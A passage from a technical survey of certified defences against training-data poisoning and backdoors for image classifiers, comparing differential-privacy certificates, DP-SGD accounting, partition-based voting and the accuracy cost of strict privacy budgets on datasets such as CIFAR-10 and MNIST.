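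Some of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of ε. Practitioners usually quote ε with a positive δ, and Gaussian noise gives more group protection than can be inferred from that pair alone. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the three μ values for p = 0.99 correspond to ε of about 0.86, 0.069 and 0.025. A strict but recognisable budget is therefore enough to certify against ten poisons, but not a hundred. At the same δ and p, the least Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1 certifies against eight poisons, and the least that satisfies ε = 8 certifies against one.

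These budgets can also be converted into DP-SGD settings. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports that when the noise multiplier σ is large compared with the sampling rate q, one step behaves much like Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. Over T steps this gives μ ≈ q√T/σ. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, use σ = 3 and batches of 128. Eight passes over the data take 3,125 steps, so μ is about 0.048, or ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At p = 0.99, the condition then holds for up to about 48 poisons. Certifying against 250 with the same number of steps would require a noise multiplier of about 15.

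### When several labels share the failures

The majority condition allows for the worst case, in which all the failures produce the same wrong label. With ten labels, the failures may spread more evenly across the wrong labels, and the winning label can then lead with a share below one half.

Liu and colleagues prove a general condition for this case, which compares a lower limit for the leader with an upper limit for each rival, as in the road-sign example. Each limit may come from any privacy bound the algorithm satisfies, so the defender can pick the most favourable one for the leader and another for the rivals. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* does the same with the algorithm's whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. If δ_k(ε) is the smallest δ that holds at ε for a group of k changes, the prediction is safe when

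max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ_k(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ_k(ε)) > 1,

where p₁ is a lower bound on the leader's probability and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The first maximum is the lowest the leader can fall. The second is the lowest that the combined probability of everything except the runner-up can fall, so one minus it is the highest the runner-up can rise.

The gain is modest. If p₁ = 0.99 and the remaining 1% is split evenly among nine other labels, kε can reach about 5.0 instead of 3.9 under the sharpest version of the group bound for pure DP, and kμ can reach 2.7 instead of 2.3 under Gaussian DP. For 250 poisons, the limit on ε rises from 0.016 to 0.020. The defender also has to prove that each of the other labels is that rare, which takes more evidence than observing that none of them came up.

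### Why training many models limits the certificate

Because p is an average over training runs, a single trained network is not enough to determine it. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the corresponding average for a deep classifier cannot be computed exactly, so the certifier has to draw samples and derive a bound that holds with high probability. When the randomness is in the training, each sample is a fully trained model.

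Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each of two small image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). For CIFAR-10 they trained 500, each on a subset of 10,000 photographs. They counted how many models predicted each label and computed confidence bounds with an error probability of 0.001. They list the need to train so many models as a limitation, and expect it to restrict the method to systems that are particularly sensitive to attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also samples many models, but notes that this happens offline and can run in parallel.

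Even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about p, the true probability that a training run gives the winning label. N independent models all give that label with probability p^N. To claim a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence, the certifier has to exclude every value for which unanimity would have had a chance below 0.001. The smallest value left is 0.001^(1/N). For N = 1,000 this is 0.9931, so up to 0.69% of training runs could still fail.

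That limits the certificate whatever the true p is. With 1,000 models, kε has to stay below 4.29 and kμ below 2.46. A procedure that always gives the right label gets the same certificate as one that fails once in ten thousand runs, if none of those failures appears in the sample.

| Models trained, all agreeing | Lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence | Limit on kε | Limit on kμ | Most poisons at ε = 0.1 | Most poisons at μ = 0.1 |
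|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 2.01 | 1.50 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 4.29 | 2.46 | 42 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 6.58 | 3.20 | 65 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 8.89 | 3.81 | 88 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 11.19 | 4.35 | 111 | 43 |

Under pure DP, using ten times as many models raises the limit on kε by ln 10, or about 2.3. This adds 23 poisons to the certificate at ε = 0.1 and two or three at ε = 1. Under Gaussian DP, each further tenfold increase adds fewer poisons than the last. Even under pure DP, certifying against 100 poisons at ε = 0.1 would take about 304,000 unanimous models, and certifying against 250 would take about a trillion. Lowering ε requires far fewer models. With 1,000 models, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of poisons covered from 42 to 428, if the models still agree.

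In practice, p usually has to be estimated from a finite number of models. If 990 of 1,000 models agree, the estimate of p is 0.99, but its 99.9% lower confidence bound is 0.976. Using that bound reduces the limit on kε from the 3.91 assumed in the table of budgets to 3.04, and the ε needed for 250 poisons from 0.016 to 0.012.

The confidence level also applies to one test input at a time. With an error probability of 0.001 per input, an average of up to ten bounds in 10,000 can be false. A certifier can divide the permitted error by 10,000 to make all the bounds hold at once with 99.9% confidence, but this lowers the limit on kε for 1,000 unanimous models from 4.29 to 3.44.

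Using the models' scores instead of their votes doesn't remove the limit. A network usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues also certify the average score. But if one run in a thousand produces a model that gives the winning label a score of 0, a sample of 1,000 models will miss such runs more than a third of the time, however precise the other scores are. Any bound that assumes nothing about the distribution of scores has to allow for these missed runs.

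The extra margin from having several labels also mostly disappears. After 1,000 unanimous votes, the data still can't rule out that one rival label has a probability of 0.69%, so the certifier must again use the majority condition.

### Computing the probability instead of sampling it

For simple models, a lower limit on p can be calculated instead of estimated by sampling. Rosenfeld and colleagues certify linear classifiers against attackers who change training labels but not inputs. Their two-label version flips each training label with probability q, fits a least-squares classifier and predicts. Because the classifier is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the labels. The Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on the tails of such sums, then gives a lower limit on p without training extra models. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, and p can be as close to 1 as the calculation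 supports.

The condition they derive by comparing the distributions of the randomised labels is

k ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2 · (1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))).

Randomly flipping labels is a differentially private mechanism, with ε = ln((1 − q)/q) for a change to one label, so the formula for flipped labels can be compared with the general condition. At ε = 0.1 (q = 0.475) and p = 0.99, the general condition covers 39 changed labels and the formula for flipped labels covers 323.

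The difference arises because each label has its own independent noise. An attacker who changes k labels shifts the data in k separate directions, so the total shift grows only with √k. In DP-SGD, k poisons share the same noise and can all push the model in the same direction, so the factor k in kε and kμ has to cover that case. With flipped labels, the ε needed for 250 changes is about 0.11 instead of 0.016.

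Flipping at that rate reverses about 47% of the labels, which leaves the classifier very little signal to learn from. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who inserts new examples or alters the inputs, as most backdoor attacks do.

### When failure is exponentially rare

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, give a theoretical route to much larger poison counts. They consider an algorithm with an (ε, δ) guarantee and a set of outputs that count as good, such as estimates close enough to the truth. If the algorithm misses this set with probability at most β on clean data, then after k changes it misses with probability at most

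e^(kε) · (β + kδ).

The proof is the familiar chain of single changes. When δ = 0 and "good" means a model that gives the winning label, it yields the majority condition above. They add the question of how small the failure probability β can get. The algorithm tolerates on the order of ln(1/β)/ε changes, so if β is exponentially small in the size of the dataset, it tolerates corruption of a constant fraction of that dataset.

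This can happen when an algorithm chooses from a fixed list of candidates. The exponential mechanism, a standard private algorithm, picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(ε · score/2), where altering one example changes any score by at most 1. Suppose it chooses among 1,000 classifiers using 100,000 training examples, and each classifier's score is the number of examples it labels correctly. The best classifier gets 90,000 right and no other gets more than 80,000. At ε = 0.1, each of the others is at most e^(−500) times as likely to be picked as the best, so the chance of picking any of them is at most about 10⁻²¹⁴. The majority condition then certifies the choice against about 4,900 altered examples, nearly 5% of the data.

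This is close to the most that any method could certify. Each altered example can take one point from the best candidate and give one to a rival, so 5,000 altered examples can produce a tie. The privacy argument falls less than 2% short of that limit, at the same ε = 0.1 where a sample of 1,000 unanimous models certifies 42 poisons. It gets this close because β comes directly from the mechanism's formula rather than from an experiment, which could not confirm a probability of 10⁻²¹⁴.

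Repetition, the usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable, doesn't help. Running the algorithm t times and combining the answers can cut the failure probability β exponentially in t, but under basic accounting the total privacy loss grows to tε. Since ln(1/β) and the privacy budget both grow in proportion to t, their ratio doesn't change. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the small failure probability has to come from the design of the private algorithm.

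The theorem also requires δ to be exponentially small or zero. With a conventional δ of one in a million and ε = 1, the δ term alone limits the tolerable number of changes to roughly a dozen, however small β is. Georgiev and Hopkins have a similar result for concentrated DP, which has no fixed δ and so suits Gaussian noise better. But Gaussian noise requires even rarer failures. For 250 poisons at ε = 0.1, pure DP requires a failure probability below 7 × 10⁻¹², while Gaussian DP at μ = 0.1 requires one below about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸.

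### Where such guarantees exist

Georgiev and Hopkins obtain this kind of robustness mostly for statistical estimation problems. One is hypothesis selection, where the algorithm chooses from a list the distribution that best fits the data. Another is estimating the mean of a Gaussian whose covariance is unknown, with the error measured relative to that covariance. The problem they study in most detail is sparse mean estimation, where the data have many coordinates but the mean is nonzero in only s of them.

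Two private algorithms for that last problem can appear equally good but differ greatly in robustness. In one group, the number of samples needed, n, grows roughly with s² + ln(1/β), where s is the number of non-zero coordinates and β is the failure probability. Beyond about s² samples, every additional sample can go towards lowering β, so the tolerable fraction of corrupted data stays nearly constant, shrinking only with powers of logarithms. In the other group, n grows with s² · ln(1/β). The ratio of ln(1/β) to n then stays at about 1/s² however many samples there are, and at fixed accuracy the theorem covers only a corrupted fraction of that order. With a hundred non-zero coordinates, that is about one example in 10,000, before constants.

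The more robust algorithms generally need more computation. Some that Georgiev and Hopkins analyse take exponential time. Their main new algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it has to solve large semidefinite programs, a demanding type of optimisation problem, and its guarantee holds only when the number of non-zero coordinates is fairly large. The simple algorithm they propose for practical use runs in linear time but is one of the less robust ones.

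Georgiev and Hopkins also give evidence that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. A parity function computes whether an unknown subset of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and private algorithms can learn such functions from clean examples in polynomial time. Georgiev and Hopkins prove that no polynomial-time private algorithm for this task can fail as rarely as an exponential-time one can, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Such an algorithm could also learn parities from partly corrupted labels, which is known to be computationally hard. Even for a learning problem this simple, an efficient private algorithm may be accurate but not reliable enough for the theorem to guarantee much against large attacks.

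The theorem applies to any private algorithm, including one that trains a deep network. If DP-SGD's privacy guarantee were pure, a proof that its probability β of failing on a given input is below 10⁻¹² would give a certificate for 250 poisons at ε = 0.1. For the exponential mechanism, a bound on β follows from a short formula, and for Gaussian mean estimation it follows from assumptions about how the data arise. Neither is available for a network trained by thousands of noisy steps on a loss with no simple shape, and none of these papers derives such a bound for one. Liu and colleagues and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* therefore estimate p from trained models, so the sampling limit applies to their certificates.

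## How many poisons the best certificates cover

Researchers have trained the many models that a certificate requires and measured how many poisons it covers. The published figures for image classifiers range from about ten to a few hundred, depending on the method. The higher figures come from a proof that turned out to contain an error, or from easier tasks and weaker attackers.

### Certificates measured with DP-SGD

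Liu and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used a simple tutorial network and the larger ResNet-18. Their radius counts additions and removals, so an altered image counts twice.

On Fashion-MNIST, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at a radius of 80. This is the share of test images for which the most common answer was correct and the bound guaranteed that 80 additions or removals could not change it. None of the earlier methods they tested exceeded 27.23% at that radius. Their median radius was 56% larger than that of bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data, and their maximum was 130% larger. On CIFAR-10, their largest radius was about twice that of the other methods. In the paper's summary, they claim guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones.

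Every method used the same network architecture, and the size of the bagging samples was chosen so that both methods were equally accurate without an attack. As usual, more noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy on clean data, and harder datasets tolerated less noise. The ResNet-18 comparison used a noise multiplier of only 0.2, while the others used 3.

Even at face value, the Fashion-MNIST result covers 80 changes in a training set of 60,000 images, or 0.13% of the data.

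### An error in the group bound

The large radii depend on a theorem about groups of examples in DP-SGD. If each example enters a batch with probability q, a batch contains at least one of k poisons with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Liu and colleagues took the known Rényi bound for a single example, replaced q with this larger probability, and left the noise multiplier σ unchanged.

The published proof assumes that the poisons in a batch can move the gradient sum by at most C, however many there are. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that this is wrong when a batch contains several poisons. Each poison's clipped gradient can move the sum by up to C, so k poisons can move it by up to kC.

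The error is easy to see when every step trains on the full dataset (q = 1). Every batch then contains a poison for any k ≥ 1, so the published bound is the same for one poison as for a thousand. But a thousand poisons with identical gradients can shift the gradient sum a thousand times as far as one can, while the noise stays the same.

The corrected theorem keeps the larger sampling probability but divides the noise multiplier by k. This makes the bound valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch that contains any poison as if it contained all k poisons.

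The Fashion-MNIST settings show how far apart the two bounds are. With batches of 128 from 60,000 images, q is about 0.0021. For 80 added poisons, a batch contains none of them 84.3% of the time, exactly one 14.4% of the time, and two or more 1.3% of the time. The chance that all 80 meet in one batch is about 10⁻²¹⁴. At σ = 3, the Rényi divergence of order 2 for one training step comes out as follows:

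| Calculation for 80 added poisons | Divergence per step, order 2 |
|---|---|
| Published bound | 0.0029 |
| Exact worst case | 0.0035 |
| Corrected bound | 707 |

The published bound is about 17% too low here, so it isn't valid, but it is far closer to the true value than the corrected bound is. But at order 3, the exact divergence is already above 300, because the batch containing all 80 poisons dominates the result despite its tiny probability. Rényi accounting therefore works poorly for large groups, even when the analyst applies it correctly.

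The error affects every radius that Liu and colleagues derived from the theorem, including the 52.21% at radius 80 and the claim to have doubled earlier radii. Their results for bagging and partition voting rest on other proofs. Because the proof is faulty, the paper hasn't shown that those predictions withstand 80 poisons, though they still might. Someone would have to redo the accounting for the same models to find out which radii still hold. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* applies the corrected bound only to its own models.

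### Counting the poisons in each batch

The same paper replaces the Rényi bound with an exact calculation for DP-SGD. Suppose the attacker removes b clean examples and adds a poisons, with a + b = k. The removed examples can appear only in batches from the clean data, and the added ones only in batches from the poisoned data. In the worst case, the removed examples all shift the gradient sum in one direction and the added ones all shift it in the opposite direction.

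Measured in units of the clipping threshold, the two versions of one training step are then

- on clean data, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ centred at i, where i is the number of removed examples in the batch;
- on poisoned data, a Gaussian with the same standard deviation centred at −j, where j is the number of added examples in the batch.

The variables i and j follow binomial distributions with b and a trials, respectively, and success probability q. Each version is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, in which a batch with one poison counts as one poison and a batch with all of them is weighted by its tiny true probability.

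A numerical accountant combines these mixtures over all training steps and produces the curve of (ε, δ) pairs for the group. The certifier then checks the condition from the previous section. It must repeat this for every split of k into additions and removals, so k = 100 requires 101 checks.

Checking each split separately gives larger certificates than checking one merged curve that takes the largest δ at every ε. One split may have the largest δ at a small ε and another at a large ε, so the merged curve can describe an attack worse than any single split allows. The attacker has to choose one split, so a prediction that passes the check for every split is safe.

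No method can improve on the resulting certificate without using more information about the model or the data. The certificate still assumes that every poison produces a full-length gradient in the most harmful direction, which real training examples may not be able to do.

The paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 start from a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then train it with σ = 3, batches of 128 and a clipping threshold of 1, for eight passes over the data in the main comparison. Each image contributes a gradient averaged over 50 randomly altered copies, which improves the accuracy of private training. The certificate covers changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images, but not poisoning of the ImageNet pretraining data.

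In the paper's experiments on both datasets, certified accuracy is higher with exact accounting than with Rényi accounting. Certified accuracy at a given radius falls when training makes more passes over the data, because each pass gives every poison another chance to enter a batch.

### The radius for CIFAR-10

When 99% of training runs agree on a prediction, the radius is 48, which covers 48 inserted images or 24 altered ones. The paper doesn't give a radius for a typical prediction, so this one is calculated from its CIFAR-10 settings (μ ≈ 0.0477), using the Gaussian approximation as in the previous section.

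For the same training run, the usual (ε, δ) group formula covers only 25 changes at δ = 10⁻⁵. It covers 40 with the best (ε, δ) pair for the group, which has a smaller ε and a δ above 10⁻³.

Longer training reduces the radius. Increasing the number of passes from eight to fifteen raises μ to 0.065 and lowers the radius from 48 to 35. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, eight passes give μ ≈ 0.0435 and a radius of 53.

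These figures assume that p, the share of runs that give the winning label, is known to be 0.99. With 1,000 models that all agree, the sampling limit from the previous section allows a radius of 51 on CIFAR-10. A million unanimous models would raise the radius only to 91.

At a radius of 250 and the same settings, kμ = 11.9. The certificate would then hold only if fewer than about 4 in 10³³ training runs gave a different label, and confirming this by sampling would take more than 10³³ models. The exact calculation removes the slack in the accounting, but the Gaussian tail still makes certifying against 250 poisons infeasible at this noise level.

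### Voting over separate parts of the data

Another family of certificates adds no noise. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of N parts. The defender trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every test input. An inserted or removed example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) restates the resulting guarantee. Moving one vote from the leading label to a rival reduces the lead by two, so the prediction is safe against k changed votes if the lead over every other label is at least 2k votes, or 2k + 1 where a tie would go to the rival.

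Suppose 90 of 100 models answer "cat" and the other 10 answer "dog". The lead is 80 votes, so the certificate covers 40 changes if "cat" wins ties and 39 if it doesn't. With a unanimous vote, these limits rise to 50 and 49. No prediction by 100 models can have a certified radius above 50, because 51 changes could give the attacker a majority of the votes.

This proof assumes that the attacker completely controls the answer of any model whose part of the training data contains a poison. But poisons in different parts can't reinforce one another, so the damage adds up instead of multiplying.

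*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* describes the method in privacy terms by supposing that the defender picks one of the N parts at random and trains only on that part. A single change affects the chosen part with probability at most 1/N, so the procedure has ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. For k changes, δ is k/N, because setting ε = 0 removes the factor e^(kε) from the group formula and leaves only the linear term.

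This would be a very poor privacy guarantee. With 100 parts, δ is 0.01, while the usual advice for CIFAR-10 is a value far below 1/50,000. A model trained on one part can reveal everything about the examples in it. But losing one vote per poison is acceptable in a vote among 100 models, so a defender who only cares about poisoning has no reason to keep δ as small as good privacy requires.

The table compares this method with the CIFAR-10 run worked out above. It assumes that all the dissenting votes or runs favour the same rival and that the original label wins ties.

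| Share giving the winning label | DP-SGD, group formula at δ = 10⁻⁵ | DP-SGD, Gaussian approximation | Voting over 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 48 | 49 |

At the same level of agreement, voting covers more poisons than DP-SGD in every row, and its advantage is greatest when the models disagree. But that agreement is harder to reach with voting because each model trains on less data. For CIFAR-10, each voting model trains on about 500 images, while each DP-SGD model can draw on all 50,000.

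Voting also avoids the sampling limit. The certifier trains all N models and counts their votes, so it has no unknown probability to estimate and the certificate holds with certainty. Bagging still has to estimate a probability, because its guarantee depends on an average over random samples. Wang and colleagues add that even a small error rate for each test set accumulates as a deployed model handles more inputs.

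Deep Partition Aggregation reportedly certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20. Methods that train on random samples certify less than 40% and less than 25%, respectively, with an error rate of 0.1%. The comparison isn't exact because those methods cover a somewhat broader range of attacks, but both kinds cover the insertion of new poisons.

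The limit rises in proportion to N. A radius of 250 requires at least 500 parts, which leaves each model about 100 CIFAR-10 images, or ten per label. Training 500 models is feasible, unlike running a test with 10³³ models, but networks trained on so few images would rarely agree.

### Reusing each example

Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, certifies against somewhat more poisons with the same data. It cuts the training set into N · d smaller pieces and gives each piece to d different models. This produces N · d models, each still trained on 1/N of the data on average. With d = 1, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

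Each poison now reaches d models instead of one, but those d models are still a fraction 1/N of all the voters. Some of them may already vote for other labels, and the attacker gains less by corrupting a model that already votes for the rival.

For example, if N = 100 and d = 16, a poison might land in a piece used by ten models that vote "cat", four that vote "dog" and two that vote for something else. In the worst case, the 12 models not already voting "dog" switch to it. The lead of "cat" over "dog", measured as a share of all votes, then falls by (1 + 10/16 − 4/16)/100, or 1.375 percentage points. Under Deep Partition Aggregation, the proof has to assume a loss of 2 points from every poison.

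The attacker chooses where to attack, so the certificate adds up the k largest possible losses. This method raised the share of test images that Wang and colleagues could certify by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same, but the defender has to train d times as many models.

Finite Aggregation improves the certificates of predictions on which the models disagree, but it doesn't raise the upper limit on the radius. If the vote is unanimous, every model that a poison reaches was voting for the leader, so each poison again reduces the lead by the full 2 points. With N = 100, the radius still can't exceed 50.

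### Limiting how far each example can change

All of these certificates allow the attacker to replace an image with anything. Rose and Oprea certify against larger numbers of poisoned images by also limiting how much each image can change. Their defender trains each model on a random bag of images and adds separate Gaussian noise to each image. The attacker may alter up to k images, each by a Euclidean distance of at most r, but may not insert or delete any.

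If a bag contains s altered images, their combined shift relative to the noise is r√s/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the image noise. The square root appears because each image has its own noise, as in the label-flipping method of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Bagging limits how many altered images each model trains on. If a bag holds 100 images and the attacker has altered 2% of the training set, the average bag contains two altered images. RAB, an earlier defence, adds noise without bagging, so every model trains on every altered image and the defender needs much more noise.

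Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They also used easier two-label versions, including MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7. In a backdoor test on MNIST-17, the attacker could shift each chosen training image and the test image by a distance of up to 1, but could not change labels. Their method kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB had no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. In a separate test, where the attacker could change labels but not the test image, some MNIST-17 certificates covered poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

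MNIST has about 13,000 training images of these two digits, so 2% is roughly 260 images and 3.5% roughly 455. These are the largest counts among the certificates described here, but they apply to a much easier problem. A model that labels every image "1" is right about half the time, and poisoning can't affect it because its output doesn't depend on the training data. Its certified accuracy would therefore be higher than 45% at any poison count. On a task with ten equally common labels, a model that always gives the same label has a certified accuracy of only 10%, which makes Wang and colleagues' 34% on CIFAR-10 more informative despite its radius of only 20.

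The limit on each image also has to be very strict. If black is 0 and white is 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range. On the full MNIST dataset, Rose and Oprea found that a limit of 1 made the certified radius substantially larger. With a limit of 2, the certificate was almost the same as for plain bagging, which places no limit on the change.

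The benefit disappears so quickly because the noise in this test had a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker moves one image in a bag by a distance of 1, the probability of any outcome can change by at most 68 percentage points. If the attacker moves it by 2, the limit is 95 points, which is barely better than assuming the attacker fully controls the bag's outcome.

More noise would mask larger changes but make the images harder to learn from. Adding noise to the labels is even riskier, because the model learns what an image shows only from its label. Rose and Oprea found that label noise improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two labels.

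To cover a backdoor trigger as well, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise on the test image. Its accountant merges the two sources of loss into one curve. In the Gaussian approximation, they combine like the sides of a right triangle, so the certificate holds while

(kμ)² + (t/s)² < (Φ⁻¹(p))²,

where t is the size of the trigger and s is now the standard deviation of the noise on the test image.

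With the MNIST settings above, p = 0.99 and s = 0.2, the certificate covers 53 poisons when there is no trigger. A trigger of size 0.2 lowers this to 48, and one of size 0.4 lowers it to 27. If the trigger is larger than about 0.47, the certificate can't guarantee that the prediction stays the same, even with clean training data.

Many backdoor triggers are much larger than this. A white patch of three by three pixels on a black background has a size of 3. To certify a prediction against that patch at p = 0.99, even with no poisons, the noise on each pixel would need a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the full range from black to white. The classifier would then have to give the same answer in 99% of runs on digits almost completely hidden by noise.

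## What such budgets cost in accuracy

A defender can meet any of these budgets by adding enough noise, but the model must still be accurate enough to be useful. On CIFAR-10, a budget strict enough to cover a few hundred poisons can lower accuracy by about 50 percentage points or by less than two, depending on how much the model has already learned from other data. The guarantee doesn't cover that other data.

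### The error in a private average

Suppose someone wants to publish the average of n numbers between 0 and 1. Altering one record moves the average by at most 1/n, and the noise has to hide a change of that size. For ε below 1, the standard rule, which Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) restate in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, calls for Gaussian noise with standard deviation

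√(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε).

With 50,000 records, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the added error is about 0.001. At ε = 0.01, the error rises to about 0.01, and reducing it to 0.001 again requires 500,000 records. The number of poisoned records the guarantee covers is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so covering ten times as many at the same accuracy requires about ten times as much data.

Gaussian DP gives an exact relation between the number of poisons and the noise needed to certify against them. The noise added to an average over n records has standard deviation 1/(nμ). A certificate against k poisons at p = 0.99 needs μ below 2.33/k, so the standard deviation must exceed k/(2.33n). The k poisons can shift the average by k/n, so the standard deviation must be at least 43% of that shift. Because this requirement depends only on k/n, a larger dataset covers more poisons at the same added error, but not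 a larger share of the data.

The effect of privacy noise on accuracy depends on how large the noise is relative to the sampling error. An average of 50,000 records with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a sampling error of about 0.0022. The noise at ε = 0.1 is less than half of that, while the noise at ε = 0.01 is more than four times as large. Accuracy can therefore change little as ε falls, then drop quickly once the noise dominates. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and privacy noise in proportion to 1/n, so the drop occurs at a smaller ε in larger datasets.

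### From one average to a trained network

DP-SGD computes a noisy average of this kind at every step. After division by the batch size B, each coordinate of the averaged gradient carries noise with standard deviation σC/B. Substituting the earlier approximation μ ≈ q√T/σ, with q = B/n, turns this into

C√T / (nμ), or at least C · k√T / (2.33n) for k poisons at p = 0.99.

This is the formula for the private average with an extra factor of √T. Taking four times as many steps doubles the noise in each one, so a defender has to choose between a few fairly clean steps and many noisy ones. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) found that each batch size has its own best number of steps.

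Batch size affects accuracy in practice, even though it cancels out of the formula. When De and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 4,096 at ε = 8, accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images rose from 66.3% to 70.0%. One reason is that the approximation becomes inaccurate when σ is small, as it is for small batches at a loose budget.

The total noise also grows with the number of parameters, because every coordinate gets its own noise. In the CIFAR-10 run from the previous section, with σ = 3 and batches of 128, the noise per coordinate is 0.023C. For a network with a million parameters, the whole noise vector is about 23C long, while the averaged gradient is never longer than C. Training can still work because the noise points in a random direction, so its component along the gradient is only 0.023C. Over many steps, the noise partly cancels while the gradient tends to keep pointing the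 same way.

De and colleagues showed that large networks can do well with DP-SGD, although several researchers had concluded otherwise from the length of the noise vector. The best network size depended on the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a 40-layer network reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a 16-layer network. At ε = 1 the smaller network was slightly ahead, 56.8% to 56.4%. If the trend continues, models with very few trainable parameters will do best at the budgets needed for a guarantee against a hundred poisons.

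### Training from scratch

With no outside data, De and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 65.9% at ε = 2, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8. The same type of network exceeds 95% when trained without differential privacy. On ImageNet, which has 1.27 million training images and 1,000 labels, they reached 32.4% at ε = 8. These were large improvements at the time, but even at ε = 1, the strictest of these budgets, the guarantee covers only eight poisons at p = 0.99.

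Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, raised the accuracy at ε = 1 to 72.3%. They first trained the network on synthetic images from random processes, such as the output of an untrained image generator, so that it learned some general visual features without photographs.

Tang and colleagues also tried budgets lower than earlier work had considered, freezing the network and training only a linear layer on top. This reached 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 40.6% at ε = 0.03, where random guessing gives 10%. Part of the loss comes from freezing the network, since the linear layer reaches only 74.1% even without noise, compared with 91.7% for a version that trains the whole network. If the noise behaves like a single Gaussian, the guarantee at p = 0.99 covers about 71 inserted images at ε = 0.1 and 213 at ε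 = 0.03. But the paper doesn't report how often separate training runs agree on each image, and a model that is right 41% of the time may have few correct predictions that reach 99% agreement.

To keep the 72.3% accuracy while covering 250 poisons instead of eight, a defender would need a μ about 29 times smaller. By the noise formula, that takes about 29 times as many images, or 1.4 million instead of 50,000. This extrapolation ignores any benefit from the extra images themselves.

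More recently, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reported much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4, but under a weaker guarantee. Their guarantee covers the training images but treats the labels as public. It doesn't protect against an attacker who plants false labels, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

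### Training one layer on pretrained features

A defender can avoid most of the noise by learning less from the data that need protection. A network pretrained on other images converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called features. The defender then privately trains only a final layer that maps features to labels. With 1,664 features and ten labels, that layer has 16,640 weights instead of millions.

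Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, also reduced the number of noisy steps. One of their methods fits the layer by least squares. It clips the feature vectors, computes the sums that the least-squares formula needs, adds Gaussian noise to each sum once, and solves for the weights. Because it makes only one pass over the data, the noise doesn't build up over thousands of steps. Another method takes ten steps and uses a noisy estimate of how the features vary together to choose a better direction for each step.

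The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy for the best method at each budget. The Tang column gives results for the full training method at ε = 8 and ε = 1, and for the linear layer at smaller ε. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, and JFT is a Google collection of billions of labelled images. The JFT features also come from a larger network.

| ε, at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Inserted images covered at p = 0.99 | Synthetic pretraining (Tang and colleagues) | ImageNet features (Mehta and colleagues) | ImageNet-21K features (Mehta and colleagues) | JFT features (Mehta and colleagues) |
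|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 85.3% | 91.1% | 96.5% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 8 | 72.3% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 71 | 57.1% | 86.5% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| 0.05 | 134 | – | 84.7% | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.03 | 213 | 40.6% | – | – | – |
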